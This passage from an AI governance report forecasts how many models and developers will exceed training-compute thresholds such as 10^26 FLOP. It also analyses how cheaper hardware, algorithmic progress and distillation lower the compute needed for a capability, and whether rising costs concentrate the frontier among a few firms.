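The scenarios' model counts differ about eightfold at both dates, but for different reasons. In the first years, the count depends most on how many models use nearly as much compute as the largest run, because 10^26 FLOP is close to the frontier. By 2030, a run of that size is average, so the number of models near the frontier hardly matters. The count then depends much more on how many models developers release in total and how they spread compute among them. Spending on the largest run has a smaller effect,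 although it differs more than thirtyfold between the scenarios.

For the near term, then, the widest disagreement is about how many models will be near the frontier, which is close to the question a licence or threshold is supposed to settle. Epoch had little evidence for this input. It calls the historical trend weak and used the historical median, three models, as its conservative value. For the aggressive scenario, it assumed that 18% of all notable models would be near the frontier. It chose 18% mainly to match an earlier forecast by its own staff.

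Epoch also calculated that training all the models in its aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of electricity in 2030, while forecasts for all AI data centres centred on about 100. The median scenario would need about 50. Epoch had already halved the aggressive scenario's assumed spending from $2 trillion to make it feasible, and still called it plausible but unlikely, so its total of 528 models is best read as an upper limit.

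Epoch tested its method on years it had held back. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5. This is a harder test than Kumar and Manning's reproduction of 2020 to 2023, though Epoch extended the trend in training compute instead of rebuilding it from spending and hardware.

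Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and Epoch's is about 30. For the end of 2027, the medians are 47 and 80, and Epoch's is at the top of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval. One likely reason for the wider gap is that Kumar and Manning assume a smaller share of compute will go to training in 2027. The agreement on 2026 is weak corroboration because both forecasts use the same database.

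### What both forecasts leave out

Both forecasts leave out models that are not notable. This hardly matters near the frontier, where almost any model costs enough to train to count as notable, but it matters a lot at lower thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch therefore warned that its totals could be too low by a factor of four or more at thresholds a hundred to a thousand times below the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts the European threshold about a thousand times below the largest training run by the end of 2028.

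Kumar and Manning also counted only models that developers release, and Epoch counted only those that become publicly known. Epoch thinks the public generally learns of the largest models, but a company could train a powerful model and use it only internally. Such a model would count as an attempt when assessing risk, but the forecasts would not include it.

Neither forecast accounts for growth in post-training compute. Epoch counted a base model and everything developed from it as one training run. Kumar and Manning included post-training in their total, but they allocated that total according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when post-training was a very small share. As post-training grows, more models could cross 10^26 through reasoning training alone, as GPT-5 may have done. Further training could also produce what the law counts as a second model. According to Epoch, guidelines for the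 EU AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

These omissions mostly lead the forecasts to underestimate how many models exceed a threshold, although a law may cover only some of those models.

Both forecasts also leave out the effect of regulation on developers, which is reasonable for a coverage threshold that costs little to comply with. If 10^26 were an enforced ceiling instead, the forecast implies that a regulator would have had to license or prevent about 80 training runs by the end of 2028.

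### What has happened since

The limited evidence so far fits Kumar and Manning's forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of these models grew from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 in mid-2025. At that pace, it would have reached 42 by the end of 2025, close to the median forecast of 45.

There is much less evidence at 10^26. Three models have known estimates above it (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4), which only just reaches the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025. Their median was seven and Epoch's was ten, so matching those medians would have required another four to seven models to cross the threshold by then. Some probably did, but developers have not disclosed enough to show how many.

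Even for known models, compute estimates can be uncertain. Epoch AI considers its speculative estimates accurate only within a factor of 30. The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a model with a speculative estimate could be placed on the wrong side of either.

The supply of chips is easier to observe. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the computing capacity of AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

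Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold annual growth refers to compute used for AI, which can grow faster than capacity if companies keep their chips busier, but only for a while. Over two years, 4.1-fold annual growth multiplies the total by 17, and 3.3-fold growth multiplies it by 11. With growth of about 3.7-fold, their variant forecast gives 18 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 and 64 by the end of 2028. The main forecast would reach 64 around the middle of 2028, so this slower growth delays the increase by about half a year. Growth of 2.5-fold would delay it more, but Kumar and Manning did not test a rate that low.

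### From models to developers

Epoch named forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work. If we know how many models each developer will have above the threshold, we can make a crude forecast by dividing the projected total of such models by that number.

On Epoch's list, 12 organisations had 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, an average of 2.75 each and a median of two. The next table is an illustration that assumes two to four models per developer. Neither research group made this calculation.

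| Median forecast | Models | Developers at 4 models each | Developers at 2 models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, end of 2026 | 77 | 19 | 39 |
| Above 10^25, end of 2028 | 165 | 41 | 83 |
| Above 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| Above 10^26, end of 2028 | 81 | 20 | 41 |
| Above 10^26, by 2030 (Epoch) | 235 | 59 | 118 |

Using Kumar and Manning's 90% interval instead of their median widens the range for the 10^26 threshold at the end of 2028 from 20–41 developers to 11–74. The American threshold might still cover only six to twelve developers at the end of 2026, but on these assumptions it would cover several times as many two years later.

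The later figures are probably too high, because the average number of models per developer rises as developers that have crossed a threshold release more models. At 10^25, the average was 1.3 at the end of 2023, 2.2 a year later and 2.75 in mid-2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first model on the list. By the end of 2028, almost four years will have passed since Grok-3 crossed 10^26, and an average of eight would not be surprising. OpenAI had eight models above the lower threshold by mid-2025. At eight models each, the forecast of 81 models would mean about ten developers.

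A few prolific companies could account for the whole increase. The median forecast adds 74 models above 10^26 between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. Five developers each releasing five a year would produce 75 in that time. OpenAI released its eight models above 10^25 at a rate of about three and a half a year, so five a year is fast but not implausible. If the five leading developers kept to OpenAI's earlier pace, they would release about 53 of the 74. If other developers released two models each, the remaining 21 would come from ten or eleven of them, for a total of about 16 developers.

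The same forecast of 81 models is therefore compatible with five, 16 or 41 developers. Dividing by the average number of models per developer across the whole list hides this range, because the list is very uneven. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic averaged more than six models each, while the other nine organisations averaged about one and a half. The number of developers depends mostly on whether more companies like those nine cross the threshold, and a forecast of models contains almost no information about that.

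If only five developers trained models above a fixed threshold, the premise that the threshold continues to separate a few companies from the rest would hold. But each would have trained about 16 models above it, so the premise that those companies do not make many more attempts themselves would fail.

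## How cheaper hardware and better algorithms put the same capability within reach of more developers

Counts and forecasts of models above a compute threshold leave out what developers can build below it. The case for a threshold depends on models below it not being dangerous enough to matter. That becomes less likely over time, as hardware gets cheaper and better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

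A given amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, costs less when chips perform more operations per dollar. The cost of developing a given capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, usually falls faster, because better training methods also reduce the number of operations needed. Cheaper compute lets more developers cross a compute threshold above which a law can apply to them, but better methods let developers reach the same capability without crossing it.

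### The falling cost of a 10^26 model

Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. This is double Heim and Koessler's estimate, mainly because theirs implies chips working at about 70% of top speed.

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor a each year, and the number of operations a dollar buys improves by a factor h, the cost of the same capability after t years is

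$139 million ÷ (a × h)^t

The following table gives the result after three years for several values of a.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Cost if hardware stays the same | Cost if hardware improves 1.35-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | $56 million |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.1 million | $2.1 million |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $640,000 | $260,000 |
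| Sixteenfold | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | $34,000 | $14,000 |

Even with threefold gains, a developer could match the original model with well under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With sixfold gains, the training run would fall in the range above 10^23 FLOP, where Epoch AI already knew of hundreds of models in 2025.

These figures cover only the chips for one successful training run. Staff, data and failed experiments could make the total several times higher, so a company with only $2 million could not train the model.

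The speed in the example is realistic. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second.

Renting an H100 became more expensive in 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, cites the data firm Silicon Data in putting the price at just under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 35% rise since January, citing another data firm, Ornn, and adds that even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent. List prices are higher still. In October, IntuitionLabs found two American providers charging $3.99, and the cloud company Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet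 Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

The run in the example costs $208 million at $3 an hour and $313 million at $4.50. So compute became more expensive in 2026, not cheaper as assumed, at least for developers who rent. But over a longer period, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) reported in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, which is 1.4-fold a year.

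A chip shortage delays the fall in the cost of a capability but is unlikely to stop it. At $4.50 per chip-hour and with no improvement in hardware, three years of threefold annual algorithmic gains would reduce the cost from $313 million to $12 million. If the price of a chip-hour tripled, one more year of gains at that rate would offset the increase, as would about seven months of gains at a sixfold annual rate.

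### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

The result depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The analysis covers only pre-training, so it leaves out most of the methods behind today's reasoning models.

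Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold a year. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and described each model's position on it as

C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The estimate of Δb, the yearly rise in b, comes from the leading models. Each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, that factor is about six.

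A small error in k has a large effect because k is in the exponent. The estimated rate is about fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues also left out models trained on the outputs of other models, although such training is one of the main ways to catch up with a leader.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are for catching up to existing capabilities. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, looks for models that matched an earlier model's benchmark score with less compute. It fits a line through these models to estimate how much the compute needed for that score falls each year. The median across all the scores is 16-fold, and an average weighted by the author's judgement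 is about 60-fold.

The rates for single scores vary widely. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one score gives about ninefold a year and another nearly 30,000-fold, from six models released within seven months. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable. He added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress. But he agreed that threefold is too low for catching up, and he forecast a roughly 13-fold fall for one score in the year to September 2026.

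Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree partly about what to measure. Followers have an advantage over the leader because they know the goal is reachable and can often train on the leader's outputs. The estimates also differ in whether they include training after pre-training, and none can use reliable compute figures for the most advanced closed models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates for pre-training ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess, including later training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

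The catch-up rate is the relevant one for the premise about models below the threshold, because that premise concerns how soon others can reproduce what a leader has already done. Extending the highest rates for long would be a mistake, because three years at 60-fold a year would bring the cost in the example down to $643. MIRI expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

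The same rates show how long a capability stays above a fixed threshold. If the first model to have it used C operations and the threshold is T, a developer can reproduce it below the threshold after

log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(a) years

The next table applies this to the American threshold of 10^26. The first row uses Grok 4, the largest known run, and the second uses the run the trend would have produced a year later.

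| Compute of the first model | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixteenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 35 months | 22 months | 14 months |

As the largest training runs grow, new capabilities first appear further above a fixed compute threshold, and the compute they require takes longer to fall below it. The threshold can therefore restrict access to the newest capabilities for a while, even as it stops restricting access to older ones. If an older capability was already dangerous, the threshold only delayed its spread.

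### Wider access and a moving lead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time. This also helps the richest developers, so they usually reach each new level first.

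If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, and a leader has just paid $139 million for a new capability, a developer with $50 million can afford it after about nine months, one with $5 million after 2.4 years, and one with $500,000 after four years. Each tenfold reduction in budget adds about 20 months, or about 13 months if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first among the largest investors and then spread. They see the delay as a chance to prepare. For instance, a leading developer could use its model to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. In other fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have so large an advantage that even a better model would do little to help defenders.

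The leaders may also keep moving ahead by spending more each year, but the access effect remains. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it is still just as dangerous when another developer has a better one.

### Whether smaller developers gain as much

These calculations assume that a better method reduces everyone's costs by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To find out which innovations lay behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they trained small language models and removed the innovations one at a time. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

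The switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, mattered much more, but only for models trained with large amounts of compute. Its predecessor, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to a compute budget typical of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that early Transformers were 352 times as efficient as LSTMs. This switch and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a developer using only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the whole period might be just twentyfold, less than the gain from hardware.

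The direction of this result is better supported than the numbers. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend them by about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* earlier found almost no sign that progress depends on scale, but it inferred this from a mixed collection of historical models, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. A literature review by University of Chicago researchers, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

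The finding is somewhat reassuring about hobbyists and university laboratories, but much less so about companies just below a threshold. A developer with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has five billion times as much compute as the small developer in the comparison, and can expect nearly the same benefit from a new method as a rival with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The switch to Transformers has already happened, which is a more serious difficulty for the falling-cost example. A capability that first appears in a Transformer already benefits from the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, so only newer methods or better data can reduce the compute it needs. Progress has continued since the switch, however. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from such comparisons that efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year, and thinks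 better data explains much of recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data in their experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests an alternative explanation, that past gains favoured large runs because developers were looking for methods that suited large runs. If this is right, an enforced compute ceiling would encourage researchers to look for methods that work below it, and gains there could speed up.

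Three members of the same research group reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will catch up because the returns to compute diminish. They use a scaling law in which a model's loss is

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Ten times the compute reduces the part of the loss that training can remove by only 30%. One analysis compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. The gap between their losses widens for a little over three years and then shrinks.

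On these assumptions, the gap shrinks slowly, with 44% of its maximum remaining after ten years. By then, the leader would be spending more than 300,000 times as much. With an older scaling law, the gap would not start to shrink for about ten years. The leaders could therefore still be pulling away during the first several years of a licensing scheme.

Models with similar loss may also differ greatly in what they can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether small developers catch up depends on whether the measure has an upper limit. The success rate on one-hour tasks can't exceed 100%, so small developers eventually catch up on it. The length of task that a model completes half the time has no obvious limit, so the leader can stay ahead on that measure indefinitely, even as others catch up on the first. In chess, for example, a cheap phone now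 beats the world champion, but a stronger program can still beat the phone.

Once a model can reliably reproduce a software exploit or guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues expect many developers with small budgets to reach such levels in time, and describe limits on compute as a delay in these cases. Other dangerous capabilities have no upper limit, such as the number of targets a model can attack, or depend on the opponent, such as how well a model adapts to active defenders. Small developers may never catch up with larger ones on these.

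They also say that scale-dependent progress does not change their result, because it has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. The group's two lines of work are therefore compatible. Large developers gain more from new methods, which delays convergence on measures with a limit but does not prevent it. Secrecy would also delay it, since the model assumes that some progress in hardware and methods reaches everyone.

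### Ways round a limit on training compute

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, lets a developer transfer some of what the larger model learned with a fraction of the compute, without waiting for general progress in hardware or algorithms. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. At the same ratio, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could pass most of its ability to one trained with 3 × 10^24, though nobody has shown that the ratio holds for models of that size. Distillation requires access to a stronger model, so it helps developers catch up more than it helps them overtake the leader.

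Compute used at inference, when a finished model answers questions, can replace some of the compute used in training. A model may reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, the same factor that separates the European and American thresholds.

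As a developer adds more inference compute, the gains diminish and each answer costs more. This is an obstacle for a criminal who needs millions of answers, but not for one who needs a single working exploit. Running models is also getting cheaper. Even on the slowest trend that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson considered, the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year. A threshold that counts only training compute does not account for the gains from inference or its falling price.

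Reinforcement learning on an existing base model is a third route. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, and rewards it for solving them. The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it on V3, whose training used about a third of the European compute threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek said training V3 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and later said turning it into R1 cost a further $294,000.

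DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming benchmarks four months after OpenAI released the first preview of o1. If Epoch's estimates are right, OpenAI used more compute than the European threshold to reach this level of reasoning, and DeepSeek reproduced it within months using less than the threshold. Nobody has shown that R1 was dangerous in the sense relevant here, and DeepSeek's cost figures are self-reported. Still, the case shows that a new capability may require above-threshold compute for only a few months.

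Counting later training towards the threshold, as the American state laws do, would not have changed the result, because training R1 from V3 added only about 5% to the chip-hours. DeepSeek also published the weights of R1 and of several smaller models distilled from it, so other developers could build on them without paying for the original training.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models reflects all these routes combined. In 2026 it was about four months overall and six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber benchmarks, so dangerous cyber capability may spread somewhat more slowly than general ability. Compute figures for the 2026 models are missing, so the lag does not prove that the open-weight developers stayed below 10^26 operations. But once they publish a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware to run it has its capabilities, and limiting training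 compute cannot reverse that.

### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier because of better data, distillation and techniques applied after training, and a count of training operations misses most of these improvements.

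Heim and Koessler accept much of this and argue that compute should serve only as a first filter. That is a good answer for a coverage threshold, as long as new dangers still appear first in the largest runs. Regulators can then examine a dangerous capability while only models above the threshold have it.

A compute threshold meant to limit a known danger to a few developers stops doing so once others can build the dangerous system with compute below the threshold. Those developers need no licence, even under a compute ceiling. A regulator could lower the threshold to catch them, but would then also catch many developers whose models pose no such danger.

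## Whether rising costs limit the frontier without any law

The effect of a licence or threshold is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a licensing scheme holds the number of frontier developers at four, each with the illustrative 2% risk. The scheme lowers the combined risk from 9.6% to 7.8% if there would otherwise have been five developers, and from 21.5% to 7.8% if there would have been twelve. The case for such a scheme therefore depends partly on how many developers could afford to be at the frontier without it.

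Rising costs may keep the number of frontier developers small without any law. The cost of any given capability falls over time, but the cost of the best capability available has kept rising because leading developers add compute faster than chips get cheaper.

### The growth in training costs

The most detailed estimate of this rise comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They studied 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They estimated the purchase price of each model's training hardware, then calculated the cost of the run as the value the hardware lost during that time, plus electricity. They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. By this method, the cost of a frontier run grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90%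 confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. A second method, based on cloud rental prices, gave costs about twice as high but almost the same growth rate.

The most expensive training run in the study was GPT-4's, at $40 million. If the trend in costs continued, the largest publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

The data end in 2023, but xAI's release of Grok 4 in mid-2025 allows a rough check. Extending the trend to that date gives a cost of about $310 million for the largest run. Grok 4's training used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $700 million at $2 an hour for an H100. Halving that to allow for the gap between the two methods gives about $350 million. The trend seems to have held until mid-2025, although both the compute estimate and the halving are approximate.

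A newcomer that buys its own hardware needs far more money at the start than the cost of a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times their estimate for the run itself. At the same ratio, a $1 billion run would need $20 billion of hardware. Staff made up another 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely.

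Experiments add to the cost. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that developers also pay for trial runs, synthetic data and models they never release. Epoch had found this pattern at OpenAI, and found it again in the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

### How much compute the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is the best recent evidence on who can pay these costs. It covers all the chips that five developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

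| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

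The shares in the last column are calculated from the medians. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the data so far cover only developers based in the United States, and the leading Chinese ones have yet to be added. But Epoch believes that the five in the table had more compute than any other developer.

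No single company dominates the group, since OpenAI used less than three times as much compute as fifth-placed SpaceXAI. But the compute needed to belong to it has risen fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about six times as much as OpenAI had two years earlier. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

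Single sites are now also very large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic held about 500,000 H100 equivalents, and xAI's two data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 between them. xAI planned to expand the second to 1.4 million.

A million H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, in about three days. Competing at the frontier therefore now costs far more than crossing that threshold. High costs may keep the number of leaders small, but they do little to limit how many developers exceed a fixed threshold.

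### An upper limit from the total supply of compute

Kumar and Manning offer a simple way to calculate how many developers could train at the largest scale. If the year's largest run uses a share s of all the compute spent on training released models, then n runs of that size need n × s of the total. They can't use more than all of it, so

n ≤ 1 ÷ s

If s is 0.5, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if s is 0.05, at most twenty can. These limits assume one such run per developer each year. If some developers do several, the limits are lower.

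The same reasoning gives a limit for somewhat smaller runs. The largest run leaves 1 − s of the compute, and a run one tenth as large uses s ÷ 10. The next table applies both limits to the shares that Kumar and Manning report. They did not calculate the last column.

| Year | Largest run | Share of that year's training compute | Most developers at the same scale | Most developers at one tenth of it or more |
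|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 46% | 2 | 12 |
| 2022 | Minerva 540B | 15% | 6 | 57 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 37% | 2 | 18 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | About 10% | 10 | 91 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers were usually lower. The limit also changes when developers enter, because a newcomer's spending increases the total and reduces s. It therefore shows how many developers there could have been at the frontier in a given year, but not whether another company with enough money would have been kept out.

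The share has no clear trend over these four years. Kumar and Manning expected it to fall as newcomers reached the largest scale, but of the newcomers they mentioned, only xAI was still training close to that scale in 2025.

The number of models close to the largest one was also fairly stable before 2024. In Kumar and Manning's data, three models came within about a factor of three of the largest run in 2020, four in 2021, and five in both 2022 and 2023. No compute threshold was in force during those years, so something other than law kept the number small.

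### Why large fixed costs favour few firms

Economists usually explain markets like this by their high fixed costs. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide the cost of an AI model into a large fixed cost for pre-training, smaller fixed costs for adapting it to particular uses, and a low cost for each answer. A company that has paid for training can serve ten times as many customers without training the model again, so its average cost per customer falls as it grows. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, which spreads the fixed cost over many markets.

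If customers pay a total of M a year above the cost of running the models, and each developer must spend F a year on new models to stay competitive, the market can support at most M ÷ F developers. Suppose F grows 2.4-fold each year. If M doubles each year, the number of developers the market can support falls by about a sixth annually. If M triples each year, that number rises by a quarter annually.

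Korinek and Vipra describe the rise in F as "a growing force towards natural monopoly", where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. They also expect M to grow as models become more useful, but leave open whether F or M will grow faster.

Close competition can drive weaker firms out sooner. In November 2024, users preferred answers from the top-ranked model, made by OpenAI, over those from the fourth-ranked, made by Anthropic, only about 58% of the time. Companies with such similar products compete on price, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which would leave little money for training new ones. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of online platforms, when many companies made losses until one or a few survivors could raise their profits. They think rising investment requirements help explain why three start-ups,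 Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, gave up most of their independence to Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024.

The comparison with online platforms is weaker in one respect. People join a social network because others are on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. A company with more users does collect more data for training. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a theoretical paper from 2026, this effect pushes the industry towards monopoly once the benefit of user data is large enough relative to the speed at which the data lose their value. But Korinek and Vipra say that user data are not the main source of improvement in AI models. They also cite work by Joshua Gans showing that followers can gain more than leaders if the returns to extra data diminish quickly.

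Developers' use of their best models to help build the next ones may be a stronger reason to expect a growing lead. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the company with the best internal model improves fastest and moves further ahead. This would reduce the number of developers at the frontier even if the cost of compute didn't rise.

### Newcomers, governments and cloud companies

xAI is the best evidence against the view that high costs keep newcomers out. It reached the top three in a widely used ranking of language models within 17 months of its founding in March 2023, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. Few people can spend as much as Elon Musk, however, and staying near the top has been harder. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole first Memphis data centre and part of the second to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year, according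 to Epoch AI.

Later start-ups have raised large sums, though not by the leaders' standards. Reflection AI has confirmed investments of $2.13 billion, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 before it had released a model. At the rate OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, Ineffable's money would last eight days and Reflection's about sixteen. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) adds that frontier work requires access to data and a tolerance for long losses, which favours companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta.

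FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* covers six of these start-ups and concludes that three are not on course to reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little confidence, and the author had publicly backed Anthropic to lead, so may be inclined to expect the leaders to stay in front. The frontier also keeps moving, so a start-up could fail to catch up for ten years and still build a system as capable as the best of 2026 long before then.

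Governments are another source of money. India is spending $1.25 billion on its own datasets and models, and Canada, China, France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are combining subsidies with other investments, according to S&P Global (2026). India's programme would cover about nine days of OpenAI's planned compute spending. China can spend much more, and its latest state semiconductor fund, at $47.5 billion, is nearly as large as OpenAI's planned compute spending for a year. But the fund is for making chips rather than training models, and when Korinek and Vipra wrote, China still depended on foreign suppliers for part of the chipmaking process.

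Cloud and chip companies often finance several rival AI developers at once. By late 2024 Nvidia and Microsoft had each invested in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral, and Alibaba and Tencent had each invested in the Chinese developers Baichuan and Moonshot. A company that sells chips or rents out data centres has good reason to want more than one large customer. OpenAI evidently saw such investments as a threat, because in October 2024 it asked its new investors not to fund its rivals.

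Renting hardware also removes much of the initial cost. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so neither had to pay the full purchase price before starting. Google even rents chips to Anthropic that DeepMind could otherwise use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* excludes these from its figure for DeepMind.

As costs rise, entry to the frontier depends on a few suppliers of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies can help a newcomer reach the frontier as long as they compete for customers. If they served only their existing partners, few newcomers could get enough chips.

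### Which force has been stronger since 2025

*AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the economic research, finds that AI both lowers barriers to entry and strengthens dominant firms. For the most expensive models, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly points towards concentration.

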